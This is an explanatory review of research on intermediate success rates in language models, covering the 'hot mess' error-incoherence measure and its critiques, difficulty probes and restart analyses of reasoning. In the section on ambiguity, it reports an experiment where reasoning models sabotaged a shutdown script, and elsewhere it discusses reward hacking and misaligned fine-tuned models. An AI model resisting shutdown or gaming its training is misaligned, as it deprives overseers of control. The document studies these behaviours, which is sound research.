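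$$\underbrace{2(1-p)}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong }c} q_c^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{1-\sum_{\text{all }c} q_c^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance is the chance that two runs give different answers. Error-incoherence is 0 for the fixed-error prompt in the opening example, 0.5 for the scattered-error prompt and 0.85 for the mostly right prompt.

These values distinguish the two prompts in the bar at 0, but they also show that error-incoherence does not measure how unpredictable a model is. The prompt that the model usually gets right has the highest value, and a prompt with *p* = 0 cannot score above 0.5 in this version, even if the model never gives the same answer twice.

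For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This version uses logarithms instead of squares and a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. They report similar overall results with the Brier version.

On SWE-bench, where models fix problems in real software, they record whether each automatic test passes. For a single test with pass rate *p*, the error is 1−*p* and the variance is *p*(1−*p*), so the error-incoherence is *p* itself. Over a whole set of tests it is

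$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{1-\mu} = \mu(1-s)$$

where μ is the average pass rate and *s* is the between-test share of the variance, calculated in the same way as the between-prompt share. Error-incoherence on these tests is therefore high if the pass rates are diffuse, but also if the average is high.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used GPQA, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and a set of questions about AI safety. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

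The 30 runs on GPQA and MMLU used ten sets of worked examples, placed before the question, with three runs per set. The variance therefore combines chance differences between runs with the effect of changing the prompt. For the main results, the commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so their answers could express uncertainty.

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. This held in every setting when the researchers sorted questions by the average number of reasoning tokens, or SWE-bench tasks by the number of actions. The lines for different sizes of Qwen3 on GPQA were almost identical, although the larger models were more accurate.

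On SWE-bench, the error also rose with the number of actions, so the average pass rate μ fell. Error-incoherence equals μ(1−*s*), so it could rise while μ fell only if *s* fell too. The histogram of pass rates across tests was therefore less sharply divided on the longer tasks, as Zhang and colleagues' account of long reasoning would predict.

Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so this comparison can't show that length causes the variation. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each question's runs at their median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar average accuracy.

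This comparison holds the question fixed, but the length of the reasoning still depends on the model. The model may write more on runs where it has already become uncertain, in which case the extra length would be a result of the variation rather than its cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make more of them seem plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them.

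Unlike reasoning that happened to be long, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This is consistent with Kelly and colleagues' effort experiment, in which higher effort usually made correct answers easier to repeat. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more chances to go back and correct errors, but they did not establish the mechanism.

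The results for model size were mixed. The researchers sorted MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and tended to rise on the hardest, although the researchers call the rise noisy. Error-incoherence also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, but not for Llama 3.

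They also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at heading for the lowest point than at following a steady path to it.

With 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini, averaging reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged but left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance begin as equal parts of the error, averaging 32 answers lowers error-incoherence from 0.50 to about 0.03. Almost all of the remaining error is consistent, so averaging more answers would barely reduce it.

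### Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or erratic behavior

Hägele and colleagues use these results to predict how advanced AI will fail. One common worry is that a very capable system will consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. That would appear as bias, while erratic behavior that serves no goal would appear as variance. Error-incoherence rises with task length, and more capable systems will take on longer tasks, so Hägele and colleagues expect failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

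They don't conclude such systems would be safe. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, because the models will learn the wrong goal well. They therefore want relatively more research on badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its work.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes drawing conclusions about a model's goals from its benchmark errors. A small model that repeatedly fails a task may simply lack the ability, which is little evidence about whether a capable model would pursue a harmful aim. RobertM also points out that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, does not measure the amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1 but would hardly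 ever fail.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that such a model would be in a much better position, because any bad behavior would be less likely to stay consistent between copies of the model or over time. He thinks AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do not train directly for a particular mix of bias and variance. He also considers measured trends a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He described the relationship between model size and the coherence of errors as complex, and claimed only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

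The critique led to some changes. In a comment on RobertM's post, a co-author of the paper agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency". A later version of the abstract replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". In their revised online summary, Hägele and colleagues call the link with reasoning length their "most robust finding" and the link with model intelligence "inconsistent".

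### Why error-incoherence can rise as models improve

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identify a problem in the measure itself. In the experiments on model size, each answer was a single letter. Let $p_g$ be the share of runs that give the correct answer and $p_m$ the share that give the model's most common answer. They show that the KL version then simplifies to approximately

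$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

for one question. If the most common answer is correct, $p_m$ equals $p_g$ and the result is about 1, however rarely the model deviates from it.

This happens because the KL version uses a geometric mean, which almost ignores every answer except the most common one. If that answer is correct, the measured bias is nearly zero and all the remaining error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

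| The nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four correct, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each option | 0.940 |
| One correct, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, slightly above a model whose answers are spread evenly over all three options.

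The first row also weakens the inference about misaligned goals. The single error counts as variance even if the model would choose the same wrong option every time it failed. A system that failed on a ninth of its runs, always by taking the same harmful action, would therefore look entirely incoherent.

Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model always chooses the same wrong option on 40 of 100 questions and is right on 80% of runs on the other 60. In an average pass it makes 52 errors, 12 of which differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 0.23. A stronger model always chooses the same wrong option on 10 questions and is right on 90% of runs on the other 90. It makes 19 errors, 9 of which differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence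 is 0.47. The stronger model changes its answer less often, but its score is about twice as high because it has fewer consistent errors.

Graham and colleagues measured the three open model families again with four other quantities:

- the entropy of the answers, which rises as they spread over more options
- the chance that two runs disagree
- the share of runs that differ from the model's most common answer
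- how often the model fails a question it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four alternative measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The four alternatives also fell on GPQA, both overall and on its hardest fifth.

The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models gave more consistent answers, but variation caused a larger share of the errors they still made on hard questions. The total amount of variation matters more when deciding whether to trust a single answer, while the share helps in deciding whether averaging or voting could remove much of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues defined their measure as a share and noted that a model with less error can have a higher value, but the name "incoherence" makes it easy to mistake for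 the total amount.

The problem with the measure does not explain why error-incoherence rose as reasoning got longer, because accuracy fell at the same time, and lower accuracy tends to push error-incoherence down. Graham and colleagues re-examined model size, not reasoning length. Their formula also applies to single-letter answers, whereas the commercial models gave probabilities in the main comparison. The link with length therefore has better support than the link with size, although the cause of the link with length remains unclear.

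The original authors do not appear to have responded publicly to this calculation. Their replies to RobertM concern an earlier critique and do not address the effect of the geometric mean.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Even a direct measure of variation can misrepresent how a model reasons. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Graham and colleagues add that a perfectly coherent model could still give conflicting answers if the question is ambiguous or the model is indifferent between the options.

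A question is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading. In an experiment cited by Graham and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the sabotage mostly stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Different runs may have resolved the conflict between the two instructions differently.

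Indifference means that the model has no preference but has to choose something. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, asked models to choose which countries' citizens to save. If a model is indifferent, a weak association with a country's name could determine its answer. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Ambiguity is the more obvious problem on reasoning benchmarks, as the question about Alex's seats shows. Indifference in this sense should be rarer because the questions have correct answers. But a model that can't tell which of four options is correct is in a similar position, and may choose based on something as irrelevant as an option's letter.

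To reduce both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. The models could answer in their own words, so an uncertain model could give an uncertain answer each time without contradicting itself. Each model answered each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the responses into groups, separating those that one person could not sincerely give together. The researchers used the group sizes to calculate an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 responses are compatible.

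Sixteen commercial models averaged 1.06 positions per question and took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on narrow sets of bad examples to study misalignment were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

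Researchers usually evaluate such altered models by the rate of misaligned responses, which has the same weakness as a success rate. A rate of 50% could come from a model that expresses the same harmful view in half its responses, or from one that switches between unrelated characters. Some of the inconsistency may also come from damage to the model's abilities, since the insecure-code version's GSM8K score fell by 16 percentage points.

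In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked each of 20 mostly factual questions in three ways, for example with a tip, with a threat and neutrally. Where the answers varied noticeably, repeated runs with the same wording produced several times as much variation as the changes in wording did. Keeping the prompt fixed would therefore have left most of the inconsistency on those questions.

The commercial models' good results do not show that their reasoning is stable on difficult problems. Most of the models ran with reasoning off or at low effort, and the questions were short and chosen to leave little room for disagreement. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they do not treat a low score as proof of coherence. But the results suggest that some of the variation in other studies comes from unclear questions or forced choices.

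## Tracing intermediate success rates to task difficulty or to the course of a solution

Even on clear questions with one correct answer, a model's success rate can be well above 0 and well below 1. The question may be close to the limit of what the model can do, or the model may take an unreliable route to an answer it can reach. Researchers have looked for evidence in measures of difficulty that don't depend on the model's own success rate, and in the points within a solution where the chance of success changes.

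### Why the success rate alone cannot decide

Zhang and colleagues define *p* as the difficulty of a prompt for a given model, but they also treat a concentration of *p* in the middle as randomness. "Medium difficulty" and "high randomness" therefore describe the same observation, so finding them together is no evidence that one causes the other. The hardest prompts on this scale have *p* = 0, where the model counts as perfectly stable. To show that hard tasks make a model erratic, they would need a measure of difficulty other than *p*, but they rely on their own judgment of which benchmarks require strong reasoning.

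Item response theory looks like a way out because it separates the model from the question. In its simplest form, the one-parameter logistic model, the success rate of model *l* on prompt *i* is

$$p_{l,i} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_l-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_l$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the prompt's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the success rate is one half. With only one language model, however, an analyst can always solve the equation for the difficulty:

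$$b_i = \theta - \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Any set of success rates strictly between 0 and 1 fits perfectly, and adding the same number to the ability and to every difficulty changes nothing. The fit therefore adds no information to *p*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that for one fixed model the two descriptions differ only by a change of scale.

Results from several models can test the equation. Suppose one model solves prompt X 73% of the time and prompt Y 27% of the time. A stronger model that solves X 88% of the time should then solve Y 50% of the time. If it solves Y 95% of the time, the two models do not share a scale of difficulty. Even a perfect fit would not explain why a model at the limit of its ability succeeds on some runs and fails on others, because the equation assumes this variation.

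### Whether similar models struggle with the same questions

Wang found that, on MATH500, models with similar scores tend to have similar success rates on the same question. A heatmap with one row per question and one column per model shows the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, although these results are noisier because each model answered each question only once.

The agreement can be very close for related models. Wang examined two versions of a model that were trained separately from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from real differences between questions was about one sixth of that from randomness between runs, so real differences in success rate made up only about 3% of the variance in the gap between the two versions.

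This agreement suggests that the intermediate rates come from task difficulty rather than a defect in one model, but it doesn't show how the failures happen. A question with many chances to make a mistake would give every model of similar strength an intermediate rate, and each could still be erratic on it.

Equally accurate models can also differ in how consistently they solve the same tasks. In the grid-world study by Malek and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 had nearly the same average score on the same tasks, but Kimi had mixed results on more than twice as many. Wang also mentions two earlier studies in which item response models fitted language models poorly. Run-to-run noise may explain part of the poor fit, since a single answer gives little information about a question whose success rate is near one half.

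### Human difficulty as an outside measure

Difficulty scores from people avoid a problem with scores from language models, which is that the models learn from similar data. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used 58 puzzles from the New York Times Spelling Bee. Players list as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must contain one particular letter. Tuck and Verma compared the results of 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini with the newspaper's figures for how many of 10,000 players found each word.

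The models were somewhat more likely to miss words that more people missed, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.) But 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed the common words "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83% to 91% of players found. Tuck and Verma suggest that models favor words that look typical and miss valid ones with unusual spelling. Word length also affected models far more than people. As words got longer, the smallest models' chance of finding them fell by a factor of up to 71, compared with only 1.3 for people.

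The comparison is loose because the models' difficulty scores pool different configurations instead of repeating one configuration many times, and because players could use hints. Also, if half the players found a word, it may be that those players would find it every time and the others never would. This measure of human difficulty describes differences between people, not the differences between runs of one model that *p* describes.

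Human performance is therefore a weak predictor of a model's success rates. In Humanity's First Exam, categories that people found harder tended to be easier for models.

### Predicting the success rate before the model writes anything

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, offer a measure of how difficult the prompt is for that model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the first token of the answer. They then trained a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the measured success rate, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

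Their main dataset has about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores based on the results of students who took it. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual values. The last two columns are for the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at different reasoning efforts.

| What the method predicts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
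|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The model's success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| The model's success rate, from the words in the prompt | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The model's activations predicted success rates better than the prompt's wording did, so intermediate rates are at least partly a systematic result of how the model processes the question.

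Predictable success rates don't rule out erratic reasoning, though. The success rate is a fixed property of a model, its settings and a prompt, so in principle a probe could predict it perfectly even if the outcome of every run were random. A forecast of 0.5 could be exactly right without helping to predict whether the next run will succeed. Predictability shows that the odds depend on the question, but the instability explanation is about what happens after the model starts writing.

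The predictions became less accurate as gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, possibly because more of the outcome is decided during longer reasoning. But this model's success rates came from only five runs per problem, and its accuracy rose with reasoning effort. If it solved most problems in all five runs, the few remaining differences in measured success rates are largely noise, and even a perfect forecast of the underlying rates would correlate only weakly with them. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that a more flexible probe recovered much of the loss when predicting whether a majority vote would be right, although it predicted success rates less well than the simple probe.

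Difficulty for the model also became less correlated with difficulty for students. The correlation between the probe's estimates and the students' scores fell from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort. The model still wrote more on problems that students found harder, even when it solved them reliably. Long reasoning therefore doesn't always mean an intermediate success rate, although Hägele and colleagues found that variation caused a larger share of the errors when reasoning was longer.

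In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 MATH problems from English into nine other languages, changing each problem's presentation but not its mathematics. They ran eight model configurations five times on each version. Probes trained on English to predict success before generation still ranked problems usefully in the other languages, but their probabilities no longer matched the observed success rates. Spreading the same amount of training data over all ten languages reduced this mismatch by 38% to 69%, depending on the model.

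The same problem can therefore have a different *p* in each language. In an item response model, this would appear as lower ability in the weaker language, with the problems' order of difficulty largely unchanged. Translating a prompt could then move it from the upper end of the histogram to the middle without making the mathematics harder.

### How small risks add up to an intermediate rate

If a solution has *t* steps, each step is correct with the same independent probability *q*, and the model never corrects a mistake, the success rate is

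$$p = q^t$$

With a 1% chance of error per step, the success rate is 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.61 after 50 and 0.13 after 200. These rates change a great deal if the model corrects some of its errors. The table assumes that it catches a fixed share of them at random.

| Share of errors corrected | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
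| Nine in ten | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Without corrections, every task between 11 and 229 steps long would have a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9. A lower error rate moves this range to longer tasks, but for small error rates the longest task in the range is about 22 times as long as the shortest. A benchmark with a moderate spread of task lengths could therefore have an entirely diffuse distribution of success rates even if the model rarely made an error at any step.

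In this model, difficulty and instability together explain the success rate. Its logarithm is approximately minus the number of steps the task requires times the risk per step, which depends on how the language model works. Doubling the number of steps has almost the same effect on the success rate as doubling the risk per step.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula as an illustration and then test its assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models therefore only had to execute the steps accurately, without supplying any knowledge or plan of their own.

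When they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, all but the two smallest of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If the risk of error were the same on every turn, it would have to be at least 4.5%, which does not fit the near-perfect start. However, the first turn is easier than the rest because the running total starts at zero and there is nothing to add the number to.

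The risk of error also grew as the models continued. To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones. At turn 100, smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct. Adding more errors to the history made every non-reasoning model less accurate, including models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that models trained to continue a text also continue its pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect.

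Self-conditioning cannot explain why so few runs remained free of mistakes, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters on tasks where a model could still recover, because an early mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Two runs that differ by one unlucky token can then differ greatly in quality.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Among leading 2025 models with reasoning enabled, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. Under the constant-risk formula, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. These rates are rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time.

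The experiment shows that an intermediate success rate can arise on a task that requires no insight. The constant-risk formula may not fit other tasks, and it fit Opus's results in the grid world poorly. Measuring the course of a solution directly can show whether many small risks or a few large ones decided the result.

### Restarting a solution partway

Researchers can cut off a model's solution after step *t* and have the model finish it many times. The share of correct completions estimates $V_t$, the chance of success from that point. Before the first step, this chance equals the prompt's success rate, so $V_0 = p$. At the end of the solution, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

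If the model keeps sampling in its usual way, $V_t$ is the average of the values that $V_{t+1}$ can take. The chance can rise or fall at each step, but its expected change is zero. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, and their squares add up to the variance between runs:

$$p(1-p) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2\big]$$

The left side is the within-prompt variance, so this equation divides the variation between runs among the steps of the solution. At *p* = 0.5 the total is 0.25, which could come from a single step that settles the outcome or from 100 steps that each move the chance of success up or down by 0.05. Because the changes are squared, one change of 0.4 contributes as much as 64 changes of 0.05.

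The sum is hard to measure. With 50 restarts at each point, an estimate of $V_t$ near 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the difference between two neighboring estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Over 100 steps, this noise alone would add about 1.0 to the sum, four times the true total. Researchers therefore use statistical methods that look for lasting changes in $V_t$. These methods detect large jumps much more easily than a slow drift.

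The chance of eventual success also differs from the chance that the model would be right if it had to answer immediately. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) calls the first the verdict and the second the commitment. The commitment can trend predictably as the model works. For example, a model halfway through a long multiplication will usually be wrong if it has to answer at once, even if it is certain to finish correctly.

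This affects how to interpret *Oops, Wait* (2026), which interrupted models' reasoning and measured the probability of the correct answer at that point. The probability often jumped instead of rising smoothly, and a jump consistently appeared when the model reached the correct answer. But the jump may only mark when the model finished a calculation, so it doesn't show that the outcome was in doubt until then.

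### Decisive steps or gradual accumulation

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues restarted GPT-3.5's answers from every token, and from plausible alternatives it had not chosen. On 30 questions from each of seven tasks, they looked for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers. They found at least one on 27% of grade-school word problems, 43% of general-knowledge questions and 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names, but on none of the coin-flip puzzles. On most questions without an abrupt change, the model favored one answer from start to finish.

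In one question about films, the model favoured the correct actress, Robin Tunney, until it had to name someone born on a certain date. It wrote "Mia Sara", and restarts from that point almost never gave the correct answer. A second analysis estimated the chance that random sampling would at some point pick a token that led to a very different distribution of answers. This chance usually rose slowly over many tokens, with sharp increases at a few. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its short answers may not resemble those of current reasoning models.

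In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the prompts that produce a diffuse histogram. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging about 144 sentences, and restarted each solution 100 times at every sentence.

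One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer would not have revealed this rise, because the model still had to do the conversion.

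Across the ten problems, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the final answers more than sentences that carried out calculations. This suggests that the choice of method often matters more than mistakes in carrying it out, at least for this model on these problems.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the pattern on a larger scale, with 128 restarts per point on solutions to AIME 2024 problems. It kept only correct solutions to problems that the model did not always solve. The table shows the share of these solutions with each of four patterns in the chance of success: a sharp rise, a steady rise without setbacks, a sharp fall, and a rise only at the very end. One solution can count in several columns.

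| Model | Sharp rise | Steady rise | Sharp fall | Rise only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 42% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 15% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 17% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. Their figures support this for roughly half of the solutions, since between 38% and 64% had no sharp rise in the chance of success. They also prove that the chance of success, averaged over correct solutions, can't fall as the solution proceeds. This result comes from selecting solutions that succeeded, and the expected change over all solutions could still be zero.

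A success rate that rose only at the end of a solution usually meant a lucky guess. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long solution that never improved its chances, then gave the correct answer, 80, even though it wrote that its reasoning did not support it. A small success rate can therefore reflect occasional guesses rather than a method that sometimes works, and such guesses inflate pass@k.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of sudden and gradual changes. They took ten solutions to each of 180 mathematics problems from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and restarted each one 50 times at every step. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the solution's final answer by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence. In the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential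 without reasoning mode, and a smaller share were with it. Solutions to the hard AIME problems nearly always contained at least one consequential step.

A small share of consequential steps does not prove that those steps explain most of the variation, because this method ignores changes below 0.1, and enough of those can account for all of it. Du and colleagues therefore also sorted the incorrect solutions by how the chance of reaching the particular wrong answer had risen. They called the rise sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it.

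| Incorrect solutions | Sudden climb | Gradual climb | Likely from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning mode, three model sizes | 48–56% | 39–46% | 1–3% |
| With reasoning mode, 1.7 billion parameters | 24% | 59% | 12% |

Without reasoning mode, a single step was slightly more likely to decide the error than several steps together. With reasoning mode, gradual climbs were more than twice as common as sudden ones. A gradual climb could still consist of three or four large jumps, so this does not prove that errors accumulate evenly. The results for reasoning mode also come from one very small model, and the researchers left out the longest solutions.

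Du and colleagues also found that reasoning mode and larger size raised accuracy mainly by increasing the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning mode raised this share from 24% to 61%. Their conclusion that the model has effectively solved such problems before it starts to answer goes too far, because the chance of success at the start already includes the benefit of the reasoning still to come. If a model needs a long calculation but always gets it right, its chance of success is 1 before it has done any of the calculation.

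Decisive steps are also hard to spot by reading. In one geometry solution, the model wondered whether it had made an error in two sentences that looked almost the same. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the correct answer, while the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models used as judges were poor at identifying decisive steps, especially in correct solutions.

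### Findings that would favor each explanation

A decisive step in a solution is evidence that the task itself is difficult if other models also tend to fail at that step. Bachmann and colleagues gave the weak model Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of solutions by stronger models. The first 20% of a solution was often enough to improve the weak model's accuracy substantially, and it began to solve AIME 2025 problems that it had previously failed. Partial solutions from gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, also helped. The weak model apparently lacked an early idea but could do much of the rest, although a partial solution also leaves fewer steps where it could make a mistake.

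The instability explanation has better support when the outcome depends on something irrelevant or on a step the model can normally do. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' word problems, GPT-3.5's most likely final answer changed depending on whether it opened a bracket for an unnecessary remark. In an example from Bachmann and colleagues, a small Qwen2.5 model's chance of success barely changed as it set up and solved the equations for a walker's speed. It rose sharply only when the model substituted that speed into an equation it had already written, which a person would find the easiest part.

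Restarting the model from partial solutions could distinguish between the explanations for a success rate of *p* = 0.5 on a single prompt. If supplying one idea raises the rate to nearly 1, the difficulty is finding that idea. If the rate rises only a little with each part supplied, the risk of failure is spread over the whole task. Repeating the test with other models of similar accuracy would show whether the difficulty comes from the question or the model.

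On long tasks made of easy steps, intermediate success rates come from both the difficulty of the task and the course of the solution. Dividing the task into shorter parts with a check after each could raise the success rate just as effectively as using a model that makes fewer mistakes per step.
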